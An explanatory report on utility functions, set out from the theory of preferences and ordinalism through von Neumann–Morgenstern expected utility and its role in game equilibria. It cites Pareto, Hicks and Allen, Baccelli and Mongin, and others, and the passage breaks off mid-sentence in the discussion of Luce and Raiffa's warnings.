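# Utility functions as measures of preference, and the assumption that people want different things

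## Preferences, utility functions and payoffs

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists and philosophers use them to describe what people want. Decision theory is the study of how a single person chooses or ought to choose, so it uses one function at a time. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded as a branch of mathematics in 1944, studies situations where the result depends on what several people do, so it uses a separate function for each person.

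The word "utility" came into economics from the utilitarians, some of whom, like Jeremy Bentham, thought of it as a sensation with an intensity and a duration. Economists no longer use the word that way. When they write that people maximize utility, they mean that people choose whatever they rank highest among the options they believe they can have. Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that utility in this sense is not a further good that someone might want alongside health or a faster internet connection.

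### Preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of one option against another. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, picture a person's preferences as the answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person ticks one of three boxes: "I prefer x", "I prefer y", or "I regard them as equally desirable". There is no box for "I like x much better than y". Economists write x ≿ y when the person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

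The answers form a preference relation if they meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, x ≿ y or y ≿ x, or both. The person has an answer to every question.
- **Transitivity.** If x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

Sensible ways of deciding can violate completeness or transitivity. A parent who prefers one holiday to another only when both children agree cannot rank the holidays when the children disagree, so the parent's preferences are incomplete. Someone who compares flats by price, size and location might prefer whichever flat wins on two of the three. Suppose the order from best to worst is ABC on price, BCA on size and CAB on location. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so this person's preferences are not transitive.

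People also break transitivity without following any such rule. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions online, covering every pair from a set of nine holiday packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15% of the responses had no violations. In the median response, 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages violated transitivity. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the hotel, food and price listed in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equally good, but a quarter of the participants violated transitivity by ranking them differently against a third package. The questionnaire was long and tiring, and Osborne and Rubinstein wanted to show how easily intransitivity arises, so the 15% is a poor guide to how consistent people are about things that matter to them. They add that people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out a cycle,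 and revise their answers. Most economists treat the two conditions as a starting point, and Hausman says few of them think the conditions hold universally.

A second difficulty is that transitivity can become too easy to satisfy. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Someone could defend him by counting "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as two different options, which would remove the cycle. Any cycle could be removed this way. Hausman discusses a rule from the philosopher John Broome that blocks this move by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. But applying the rule requires deciding which differences it is rational to care about, so a condition that looked purely formal seems to depend partly on a view about what is worth wanting.

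### From a ranking to numbers

Imagine a person who would rather spend a week in the mountains than on the coast, and rather on the coast than at home. Here are two utility functions for this person, with numbers borrowed from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 3 | 7,326 |
| Coast | 2 | 12.6 |
| Home | 1 | −1,000,000 |

A function u represents a person's preferences if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y. Both columns meet this condition. The steps are equal in the first column, but in the second the step from home to coast is more than a hundred times the step from coast to mountains. That difference reflects nothing about the person, because the questionnaire didn't measure the size of a step. In general, if u represents someone's preferences and f is any increasing function, then f(u) represents them too. Economists call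 utility ordinal when only the order of the numbers carries information.

A person with complete and transitive preferences over finitely many options always has a utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by constructing one. They assign 1 to the worst option, or to every option tied for worst, then set those aside, assign 2 to the worst of what remains, and continue until nothing is left. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a worst option at every stage.

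Their example is a cinema with 40 rows, numbered from the screen, and 50 columns, numbered from the left. One customer wants above all to sit far back, and considers closeness to the left-hand exit only when choosing between seats in the same row. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by first letter and then by second. The customer would not move forward one row for any improvement in column. The procedure still works, giving the seat in row r and column c the utility 50r − c + 1, which runs from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best. A person can therefore have a utility function without being willing to trade one good thing for another.

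With infinitely many options the procedure can fail, and lexicographic preferences are the standard case. Hausman describes Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Let both features vary continuously between 0 and 1. Helen's preferences are complete and transitive, but she has no utility function. The proof, which Osborne and Rubinstein credit to the economist Gerard Debreu, supposes that she has one and derives a contradiction:

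1. At each level of efficiency, Helen prefers the quickest car to the slowest. The function must give the quickest a higher number, which leaves an interval between the two numbers.
2. At any higher level of efficiency, even the slowest car beats every car at the lower level. So the intervals for different levels never overlap.
3. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, that is, a ratio of two whole numbers. Picking one from each interval gives a different fraction for every level of efficiency.
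4. There are not enough fractions for this. One can arrange the fractions in an endless list, first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can hold all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

Helen's ranking has no flaw in it. The number line simply has too little room for it.

Debreu also found conditions that rule such cases out. The best-known is continuity, which means roughly that if a person prefers x to y, they also prefer options close enough to x over options close enough to y. Helen's preferences violate continuity because she prefers the quicker of two equally efficient cars, but any loss of efficiency in the quicker car, however small, reverses her preference. For bundles of goods in continuous quantities, completeness, transitivity and continuity together guarantee that a continuous utility function exists.

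A utility function can exist even when preferences are not continuous. The exact condition, which Mandler (2020) attributes to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, is that the options contain a countable order-dense subset. This means there is a set of marker options that can be arranged in a list, and whenever the person prefers x to y, some marker z satisfies x ≿ z ≿ y. Helen would need a separate marker at every level of efficiency, and there are too many levels to include even in an infinite list.

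Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found finance textbooks that omit this extra condition and claim that completeness and transitivity are enough even when quantities vary continuously. Not much is lost, though, when a utility function doesn't exist. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that one can represent any transitive ordering of alternatives by giving each option a string of numbers and comparing the strings the way a dictionary orders words, and for Helen two numbers per car are enough.

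### What different scales let one say

Whether a number supports a statement like "twice as much" depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured and had failed to agree on what measurement is. He sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

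| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that lose nothing | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Any exchange of labels | These are two different players |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | This mineral is harder |
| Interval | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | This gap is twice that gap |
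| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive number | This rod is twice as long |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales. But 40 is twice 20, while 104 is about one and a half times 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on where the scale puts zero.

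The holiday numbers are ordinal. Under u, the coast is halfway between the mountains and home, but under v it is far above the halfway point of −496,337. Both functions describe the same person equally well, so "halfway" has no meaning here, and neither does an average. If utility were cardinal, ratios of differences would be meaningful, as they are for temperature in degrees. The only permitted change would then be a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, and so changes only the unit and the zero point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained a scale of this type from how people rank gambles.

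Ordinal, interval and ratio scales, unlike nominal scales, start from a complete ranking of the things measured. Suppes (1955), in a review of *Decision Processes*, the volume that contained Debreu's result, objected to contributors who treated any relation as a scale of measurement. The classical scales are defined by which changes to their numbers are permitted, and Suppes could see no natural way to extend that definition even to partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, as the undecided parent's preferences did in the earlier example.

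### Two senses of "quantify"

Introductions to the subject can seem to contradict each other about what utility numbers measure. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, says that a utility function "quantifies degree of preference across alternatives". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory says that the numbers in an ordinal utility function are "not measuring any quantity of anything".

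Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "quantify". It can mean labelling things with numbers according to a rule, or measuring a quantity that already exists, as a tape measures the length of a rod. Every utility function quantifies preferences in the first sense. The existence proofs do not establish whether any utility function also measures an existing amount of wanting.

Theorists of measurement have had the same argument about other subjects. Stevens called any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule "measurement". The physicist Norman Campbell thought that putting things in order was not enough to count as measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts. Moving to an interval scale does not end the argument. Ernst Mach pointed out in the 1890s that thermometer fluids do not expand in proportion to one another, so temperature steps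 that are equal by one fluid are unequal by another. He concluded that there is no fact about which steps are equal until somebody picks a standard fluid. Realists about measurement reply that different instruments often agree, that newer ones improve on older ones, and that error makes no sense without a true value. That reply looks strong for temperature, but for utility it would require independent ways of measuring how much people want things, and their results would have to agree.

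### Games and payoffs

A game is a situation in which at least one person has to anticipate what others will do in order to do as well as possible. Formally, it consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player over the possible combinations of actions. A payoff is the number this function gives to an outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them, and neither knows which bridge the other will pick. The fugitive's payoff is 1 for getting across and 0 for dying, and the pursuer's is 1 if the fugitive dies and 0 otherwise.

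The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a payoff as how a player evaluates the outcome of a game, which may be a sum of money, winning, or feeling guilty. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* instead uses "pay-off" for what a player personally obtains, and lets utility depend on other people's gains as well. In this report, a payoff is always the utility itself.

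Players are commonly described as "self-interested", but Jackson and colleagues mean by this only that each player has a view of which states of the world are better and acts on that view. Suppose Ann can keep ten pounds or share them equally with a stranger, and she prefers to share. Sharing then has the higher payoff for her, although it leaves her with five pounds less, and she is as self-interested as someone who prefers to keep all the money. Someone who envies the stranger and would give up money to keep them poor is also self-interested in this sense. More generally, Hausman says that the theory of rational choice does not specify any aims that everybody must have. Under the theory, a man who prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots is not irrational unless he also prefers to stay healthy.

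This raises two questions. The first is whether utility numbers only rank options, form a scale fixed by choices between gambles, or measure how strongly people want things. The second is whether a theory built on these numbers can do without any general assumption about what people want, on the grounds that different people want different things.

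## The view that utility numbers show only an order

Microeconomics textbooks generally teach that utility is ordinal. This view, called ordinalism, became standard in economics in the first half of the twentieth century, replacing the idea that utility is an amount of satisfaction.

### Utility as an amount of satisfaction

Jeremy Bentham explained how to value a pleasure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). To a single person, its value depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it comes. To judge an act, one also considers whether its pleasures will lead to more pleasures or to pains. Then one adds up the pleasures, subtracts the pains, and repeats the sum for everyone affected. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought people already reasoned this way about property. The value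 of land depends on how long the owner will have it, how certain that is and how soon it begins. Intensity is the hardest of his quantities to measure, and he admitted that it plays no part in such valuations, because it depends on how each owner uses the land.

William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's list into economics almost unchanged, writing in *The theory of political economy* that "we must undoubtedly accept" it. Francis Edgeworth then looked for a unit of pleasure. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and counted all such increases as equal. He argued that if someone preferred one barely noticeable increase to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure, and so would really consist of at least two noticeable increases. He conceded that this was no proof. He also imagined a perfect instrument,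 the hedonimeter, that would record the level of a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve on a moving sheet. The area under the curve would be the person's happiness over that period.

Economists used amounts of satisfaction to explain what people buy. They assumed that each additional loaf of bread adds less satisfaction than the one before, which is called the law of diminishing marginal utility. A buyer with a limited income then gets the most satisfaction by dividing it among goods so that the last penny spent on each adds the same amount.

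### Pareto turns the argument round

Edgeworth also introduced the indifference curve, which joins all the combinations of goods that a person finds equally good and which made his unit unnecessary. He deduced the curves from utility, which he assumed existed, whereas Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist in Lausanne, started from the curves. Mornati (2020), in *Vilfredo Pareto*, traces the change to a talk that Pareto prepared for a student society in December 1898, and to his letters about it. Pareto wrote that to draw a curve, one has a person list the combinations that are "exactly the same" to them, without asking why. Each curve then gets a number, which is arbitrary except that preferred curves must get higher numbers. Cirillo, in *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory*, quotes Pareto's remark that the individual may even disappear, provided he leaves us "this photo of his tastes".

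In the 1898 talk, Pareto treated pleasure and pain as quantities, but added that recognizing a quantity is different from measuring it. He claimed that economic theory could do without the measurement.

### Demand without amounts

Pareto never finished rebuilding the theory on this basis. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen continued the work in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* (1934), where they replaced the main concepts of demand theory that depended on amounts of utility. They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a small unit of another.

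Suppose a person consumes x loaves of bread and y cups of coffee a month, and the utility function u = xy represents their preferences. The function v = ln x + ln y represents the same preferences, because v is the natural logarithm of u and taking logarithms preserves order. So does w = −1/(xy), which also rises whenever xy rises. The marginal utility of bread is the rate at which utility rises with extra bread. Dividing it by the marginal utility of coffee gives the rate at which the person would exchange coffee for bread.

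| Utility function | Marginal utility of bread | Cups of coffee that make up for one loaf | Effect of extra coffee on bread's marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = xy | y | y/x | Raises it |
| v = ln x + ln y | 1/x | y/x | None |
| w = −1/(xy) | 1/(x²y) | y/x | Lowers it |

Given prices and a budget, the third column is enough to work out what the person buys. Suppose a loaf costs 3, a cup costs 2 and the monthly budget is 60. At these prices, a loaf trades for one and a half cups. If the person's own rate differs from this, they can do better by buying more of one good and less of the other, so they choose the bundle where y/x = 1.5, which is 10 loaves and 15 cups. If the price of a loaf rises to 5, they buy 6 loaves and 15 cups. All three functions predict these purchases, although they assign the first bundle utilities of 150, about 5.01 and about −0.0067.

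The functions differ on everything else in the table. Under u, each extra loaf adds the same amount of utility, while under v each adds less than the one before. So whether the person has diminishing marginal utility for bread depends on which function we write down, and nothing the person buys will settle the question.

Allen gave the general reason in Hicks and Allen's *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II* (1934). Let φ be any utility function for the person, and let F be any increasing function with a positive slope. The marginal utilities of F(φ) are F′(φ)φₓ and F′(φ)φᵧ. The factor F′(φ) cancels when one divides one by the other, so the rate of exchange stays the same. But the effect of extra coffee on the marginal utility of bread becomes

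F′(φ)φₓᵧ + F″(φ)φₓφᵧ,

and F″ can be positive or negative, so this effect can have either sign. Edgeworth and Pareto had defined two goods as complementary when more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and as competitive when it lowers it. By that definition bread and coffee are complementary under u, competitive under w and neither under v. Pareto himself went on using the definition, which Cirillo counts among the signs that he never quite freed himself from the older theory.

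Hicks and Allen replaced diminishing marginal utility with a condition on the shape of the indifference curves. Under this condition, the more bread a person has given up for coffee, the more coffee it takes to make up for losing the next loaf. Starting from 10 loaves and 15 cups, the person in the example needs about 1.7 extra cups to make up for the first loaf lost and about 2.1 for the next. These numbers are the same for every utility function that ranks the combinations of bread and coffee in the same order.

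The new theory could also answer quantitative questions. For two goods, Hicks and Allen showed that the response of demand to a small price change has two parts. A fall in the price of bread makes the buyer better off, as a rise in income would, and it also makes bread cheaper relative to coffee. If k is the share of income that goes on bread, then

price response = k × income response + (1 − k) × substitution response,

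where each response is a percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in its cause. The person in the example spends half their income on bread, and both responses on the right equal 1, so bread purchases rise by one per cent when the price falls by one per cent. The formula also covers a case that Alfred Marshall had discussed, in which poor households buy less bread when bread gets cheaper. This can happen if bread takes up much of their income, they buy less of it as they get richer, and they have few close substitutes for it.

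Hammond goes further in *Rationality in Economics*, concluding that if a person has a preference ordering, it doesn't matter whether any utility function represents it. Helen has no utility function for cars, but one can still say which car she would pick from any shortlist.

Edgeworth argued for keeping the assumption that utility is measurable because theories of public finance depended on it. Hicks replied that those theories could be kept as special cases of a more general theory by adding an ethical postulate. Hicks seems right on this point. Anyone who proposes a theory of fair taxation has to judge whose losses matter more, and under ordinalism they must defend that judgement openly instead of presenting it as a measurement.

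Hicks went further, crediting Pareto with a "demonstration of the immeasurability of utility" and writing that as far as anyone's actual behaviour can show, one rising series of numbers is as good as another. Pareto's proof is sound for choices between bundles of goods, but it leaves open whether other kinds of behaviour, such as choices between gambles, could narrow down the numbers.

### Three claims inside ordinalism

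A common short argument says that utility must be ordinal because utility only represents preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, show that this argument skips a step. They break ordinalism into three claims:

- Utility functions are only a formal representation of preferences.
- Preferences are only a disposition to rank options.
- Choices tell an observer only how a person's preferences rank the options.

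Suppose that Maya prefers hot chocolate to coffee and tea to herbal tea, and that the first preference is stronger. If this difference in strength is a fact about her preferences, a utility function can represent it by putting a larger gap between hot chocolate and coffee than between tea and herbal tea. The numbers still only represent her preferences, but not every increasing transformation of them would do so, because some would make the hot chocolate gap the smaller one. Someone can therefore accept that utility only represents preferences and still think that it represents more than an order. To conclude that utility is ordinal, they must also assume that preferences are only rankings.

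Baccelli and Mongin find this extra step in Hicks's later book *Value and Capital*. Hicks began from indifference curves and added that "nothing more can be allowed". He meant to restrict the concept of utility, but he also restricted that of preference. Baccelli and Mongin think it is unclear whether Pareto's followers would have defended the restriction as part of what "preference" means or as a simplification for their theory. If it is a simplification, its success in the demand example is a good reason to leave strength of preference out of demand theory, but it doesn't show that people's preferences lack strength.

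The claim about choice gives ordinalists a better argument. When someone takes one option and leaves the others, an observer can easily infer a ranking, but it is hard to see how they could infer an intensity. The economist Oskar Lange wanted to add comparisons between changes in satisfaction to the theory. Allen replied in 1935 that no act of choice could express such comparisons, so one would have to rely on introspection or on asking people. Paul Samuelson's revealed preference approach later made choice even more central.

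Pareto's method for drawing an indifference curve also relies on asking people. An ordinalist who accepts a person's report that they are indifferent between two bundles needs a further reason to reject their report that one improvement is bigger than another. Pareto's reason was his belief that consumers could compare improvements, but not precisely enough for science. That is an empirical claim about how reliably people answer, and it could turn out to be false.

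### What an order says about differences

Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, points out that some differences between ordinal utilities can be compared, so the common claim among writers on utility that such differences have no meaning is too strong. If a person prefers a to b and b to c, then the gap from a to c is larger than the gap from a to b on every utility function that represents the ranking, because the larger gap contains the smaller one.

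In the holiday example, the gap from mountains to home is 2 on one scale and 1,007,326 on the other. The gap from mountains to coast is smaller on both, at 1 and 7,313.4. But which of two neighbouring gaps is larger depends on the scale. On the second scale, the gap from coast to home is far larger than the gap from mountains to coast. If mountains, coast and home instead score 10, 2 and 1, the gap from mountains to coast is eight times as large as the gap from coast to home.

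Baccelli works through every case for four options with no ties. He compares the difference u(a) − u(b) with the difference u(c) − u(d). Each is positive if the option named first is the better one and negative if it is the worse one. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, which fall into four groups:

| How the two differences lie | Example, best to worst | Rankings | Does the order settle which is larger? |
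|---|---|---|---|
| One positive, one negative | a, b, d, c | 12 | Yes |
| Same sign, one gap inside the other | a, c, d, b | 4 | Yes |
| Same sign, one gap wholly above the other | a, b, c, d | 4 | No |
| Same sign, gaps partly overlapping | a, c, b, d | 4 | No |

The order leaves 8 of the 24 cases undecided. In the overlapping example, the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 make the two gaps equal. Without changing the ranking, raising a's score to 10 makes the gap from a to b larger, while lowering d's score to −10 instead makes the gap from c to d larger.

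The order settles two-thirds of the cases, but 12 of those 16 only compare a positive difference with a negative one. To find which of two preferences is stronger, we need to compare differences with the same sign, and the order settles only 4 of those 12 cases.

More surprisingly, Baccelli proves that the comparisons of differences which follow from a mere ranking already satisfy all the rules that a scale of differences must obey, except completeness, because a ranking does not settle the comparison for every pair of gaps. One of these rules is that gaps add up. If the gap from a to b is at least as large as the gap from c to d, and the gap from b to e is at least as large as the gap from d to f, then the gap from a to e is at least as large as the gap from c to f. Samuelson in 1938 called this rule an "arbitrary restriction" on preferences. Baccelli concedes that one could call his result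 trivial, since it amounts to accepting a comparison exactly when all the utility functions for a ranking agree on it. But it shows that an ordinalist does have some information about differences.

Economists often discard this information. Kenneth Arrow's work on combining individual rankings into a ranking for society assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that society's ranking of a and b may depend only on how each individual ranks a against b. One gap can be seen to contain another only when there are at least three options, so the condition rules out using such facts. Baccelli concludes that ordinalists make a further decision to ignore the intensity information in a ranking, and that relying on choices does not require them to ignore it.

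An ordinalist still cannot claim that one preference is stronger than another unless the gap between one pair of options contains the gap between the other pair. This rules out diminishing marginal utility, which compares the gap between one loaf and two with the adjacent gap between two loaves and three. The limit also applies well outside economics. Suppose someone ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as coffee, tea, losing a finger and losing a hand. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but so do scores of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1, which put a gap of 997 between the drinks and a gap of 1 between the injuries. An ordinalist can report that this person would give up coffee for good to lose a finger instead of a hand, because that ranks combined outcomes. But from the ranking of the four outcomes alone, an ordinalist cannot say that the person's preference about the injuries is stronger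 than their preference about the drinks.

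## The view that choices between gambles put utility on a scale

Knowing how someone ranks outcomes is enough to work out what they buy at given prices, but not which risks they take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands, then dry but carrying an umbrella, and last of all wet. To compare the two acts, one calculates each act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

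| Utility of free and dry, dry with umbrella, wet | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 4 | 4.4 |

Both rows rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility in the first and leaving it has the higher expected utility in the second. If expected utility is to describe choices under risk, the sizes of the gaps between utilities must matter, and there must be a way to find them.

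Daniel Bernoulli used expected utility in 1738 to explain why a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. He assumed the formula, as did von Neumann and Morgenstern in the first edition of their book on games, as Mongin recounts in *The Allais paradox* (2019). They derived it from conditions on preferences in an appendix to the 1947 edition.

### Four conditions on preferences between gambles

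Decision theorists call a gamble a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. The expression pL + (1 − p)M stands for a lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. The usual modern version of the theorem has four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for every possible gamble over the outcomes. The other two apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

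- **Continuity.** If L ≿ M ≿ N, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- **Independence.** For any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that ranking every possible gamble required an unrealistic number of comparisons, and he tried to prove similar theorems using only a finite set of options.

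Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Someone violates it if they prefer a pound to nothing but would refuse the pound if it came with any risk of death.

The argument relies mainly on the independence condition. If someone prefers tea to coffee, independence requires that they also prefer "tea on heads, cake on tails" to "coffee on heads, cake on tails", whatever they think of cake. The economist Paul Samuelson defended the condition by contrasting gambles with bundles of goods. Cake can change how much a person wants tea if they get both together, but a coin toss gives them only one of the two, so the prize on tails cannot make the prize on heads better or worse.

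Most versions of the theorem also build a fifth assumption into their notation, that an even chance of getting a ticket with an even chance of winning is the same as a 25% chance of winning. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries, and points out that people may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same.

### Building the scale

The proof constructs the utility function. The person who prefers a week in the mountains to a week on the coast, and the coast to staying at home, might also rank a week at a lake between the coast and home.

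1. Give the best outcome, the mountains, a utility of 1, and the worst, home, a utility of 0.
2. Offer a choice between the coast for certain and an even chance of the mountains or home. If the person takes the coast, raise the chance of the mountains. If they take the gamble, lower it. By continuity, some chance makes them indifferent. Suppose it is 75%. Then the coast has a utility of 0.75. Suppose the same procedure gives 40% for the lake, so its utility is 0.4.
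3. Now take any other gamble, such as an even chance of the coast or the lake. By independence, one can replace the coast with its 75% gamble and the lake with its 40% gamble, and the person will be indifferent to the change.
4. The only prizes left are the mountains and home. The overall chance of the mountains is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575.
5. Independence also implies that a bigger chance of the best outcome is better. So this person prefers a plain 60% chance of the mountains to an even chance of the coast or the lake.

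The 0.575 in step 4 is the expected utility of the gamble. The same steps reduce every gamble to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the gamble's expected utility. So the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by the expected value of some function satisfies all four conditions.

The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. The textbook chapter *Utilities* follows the same procedure and notes that on a scale from 0 to 8, an outcome worth a 75% chance of the best would score 6. In general, if the expected value of *u* ranks the gambles correctly, the expected value of another function does so exactly when that function is *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. On all these scales, the coast lies three-quarters of the way from home to the mountains. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 ranked the mountains, coast and home correctly,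 but they fail for gambles because they put the coast halfway. With 3 and 1 at the ends, the coast has to score 2.5.

### Cardinal relative to a formula

Baccelli and Mongin show that choices between gambles give the interval scale that ordinalists thought impossible only if one insists on writing the person's preferences as expected utility. Under that condition, the function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Nothing in the preferences requires this form, because any increasing function of expected utility, such as its exponential or (when utilities are not negative) its square, ranks the gambles in the same order.

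Scores of 0 for home, 3 for the coast and 4 for the mountains fit the person's choices. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives new scores of 1, 8 and 16. Expected values of these new scores would rank some gambles wrongly, but their weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, ranks them correctly. The gamble with a 75% chance of the mountains and a 25% chance of home comes to 16^0.75 × 1^0.25 = 8, the same as the coast. For every gamble, the geometric mean of the new scores is 2 raised to the power of the old expected utility, so it ranks gambles in the same order as the old expected utility does.

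The two scales give different gaps. On the old scale the coast is three-quarters of the way from home to the mountains, and on the new one it is 7/15 of the way, which is less than half. No choice between gambles could show that either is right. Montesano (1985), in *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion*, makes the same point with the harmonic mean, which ranks gambles the same way if one replaces u by −1/u. In Montesano's view, utility is cardinal because von Neumann and Morgenstern chose the ordinary arithmetic mean.

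Baccelli and Mongin therefore call a utility function relatively cardinal if it is unique up to a positive affine transformation only for a given form of representation, and absolutely cardinal if it is unique to that degree without this condition. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is relatively cardinal, which is still a much tighter restriction than order alone. The arithmetic mean has a role much like that of Mach's standard fluid in thermometers, in that once one has picked it, experiments can establish which gaps are equal. It is the most convenient choice, but convenience is a weak reason to think that the gaps measure something in the person.

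### Had cardinal utility come back?

*Expected utility* (2002) describes how the return of measurable utility caused much confusion, because economists believed they had only just got rid of it. Samuelson and William Baumol at first rejected the new theory, while Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage and Jacob Marschak supported it. Both sides initially assumed that the function in the expected utility formula was interchangeable with the one earlier economists had used for choices without risk.

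Friedman and Savage argued in 1948 that because people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, the utility of money must rise at a decreasing rate over some range of wealth and at an increasing rate over another. If utility is satisfaction, this is a surprising discovery about what money does for people, but if utility only summarizes choices between gambles, it just restates the fact that people buy both. Samuelson was unimpressed, and wrote that there was "as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal". *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) repeats this remark from the historian Ivan Moscati. In *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), Moscati describes how Samuelson went from severe critic to supporter in the spring of 1950, finally persuaded by a letter from Savage.

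In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg distinguished between two ideas of utility. Earlier economists had hoped to measure utility by asking people to compare satisfactions, while von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it by asking people to choose between gambles. The two methods need not give the same numbers. Savage also warned readers of his book not to confuse the new utility with the old riskless one, and in 1958 Baumol called the new one "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

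Baccelli and Mongin's distinction resolves the apparent contradiction in Baumol's phrase. Expected utility, which scores whole gambles, is ordinal, because any increasing function of it ranks the gambles the same way. The function u, which scores outcomes inside the formula, is relatively cardinal. On this account, everyone in the dispute was partly wrong. Those who announced the return of the old cardinal utility overlooked that the new function only represents preferences. Some who thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had their own cardinal utility wrongly took it to be absolutely cardinal. Those who insisted that u was merely ordinal missed how much the formula restricts it.

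### Why games need the scale

In a game, the gaps between one player's utilities can determine what another player does. Suppose Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Row gets 2 if both play heads, 1 if both play tails, and 0 otherwise. Column gets 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

No pair of fixed choices is stable here, because one player would always do better by switching. The game has an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing how they play, only if both choose at random. Let q be the probability that Column plays heads. Row's expected utility is 2q from playing heads and 1 − q from playing tails. If heads were better, Row would always play heads, and then Column would always play tails, which would make tails better for Row. The same problem arises the other way round. So the two must be equal:

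2q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3.

If Row's 2 becomes 9, Row still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the equation becomes 9q = 1 − q, so Column plays heads with probability 1/10. Row plays heads half the time in both versions, because Row's probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs. An ordinalist who knew only the order of Row's preferences could not predict how often Column plays heads.

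A positive affine transformation, however, leaves q unchanged. Multiplying Row's original payoffs by 10 and adding 5 gives 25, 15 and 5. Row is then indifferent when 25q + 5(1 − q) = 5q + 15(1 − q), so q is still 1/3.

The construction with gambles gives the payoffs of 2 and 9 their meaning. A payoff of 2 means that Row is indifferent between matching on tails for certain and an even chance of matching on heads, with a mismatch otherwise. With a payoff of 9, a one-in-nine chance of matching on heads would make Row indifferent. Finding an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes requires only the order of the payoffs. The order is also enough if a game has only two outcomes, like the fugitive's escape or death at the bridges, because any two sets of numbers in the same order are then positive affine transformations of each other.

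### What Luce and Raiffa warned against

These numbers are assigned to fit a person's preferences and do not cause them. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed the common mistakes about the numbers, including the belief that a person prefers a gamble because it has the higher expected utility. The coast's score of 0.75 is no more the reason someone chose it than a high thermometer reading is the reason a town is hot.

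Another mistake is to count caution twice. The coast for certain and the 75% chance of the mountains both have an expected utility of 0.75. An adviser might recommend the coast because the two are equally good on average and the coast is safer. But the coast got its 0.75 because the person was indifferent between these two options, and that indifference already took into account any dislike of risk. The adviser's argument would make sense for sums of money, but not for utilities.

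The mistake that matters most for measurement concerns differences. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y. Then

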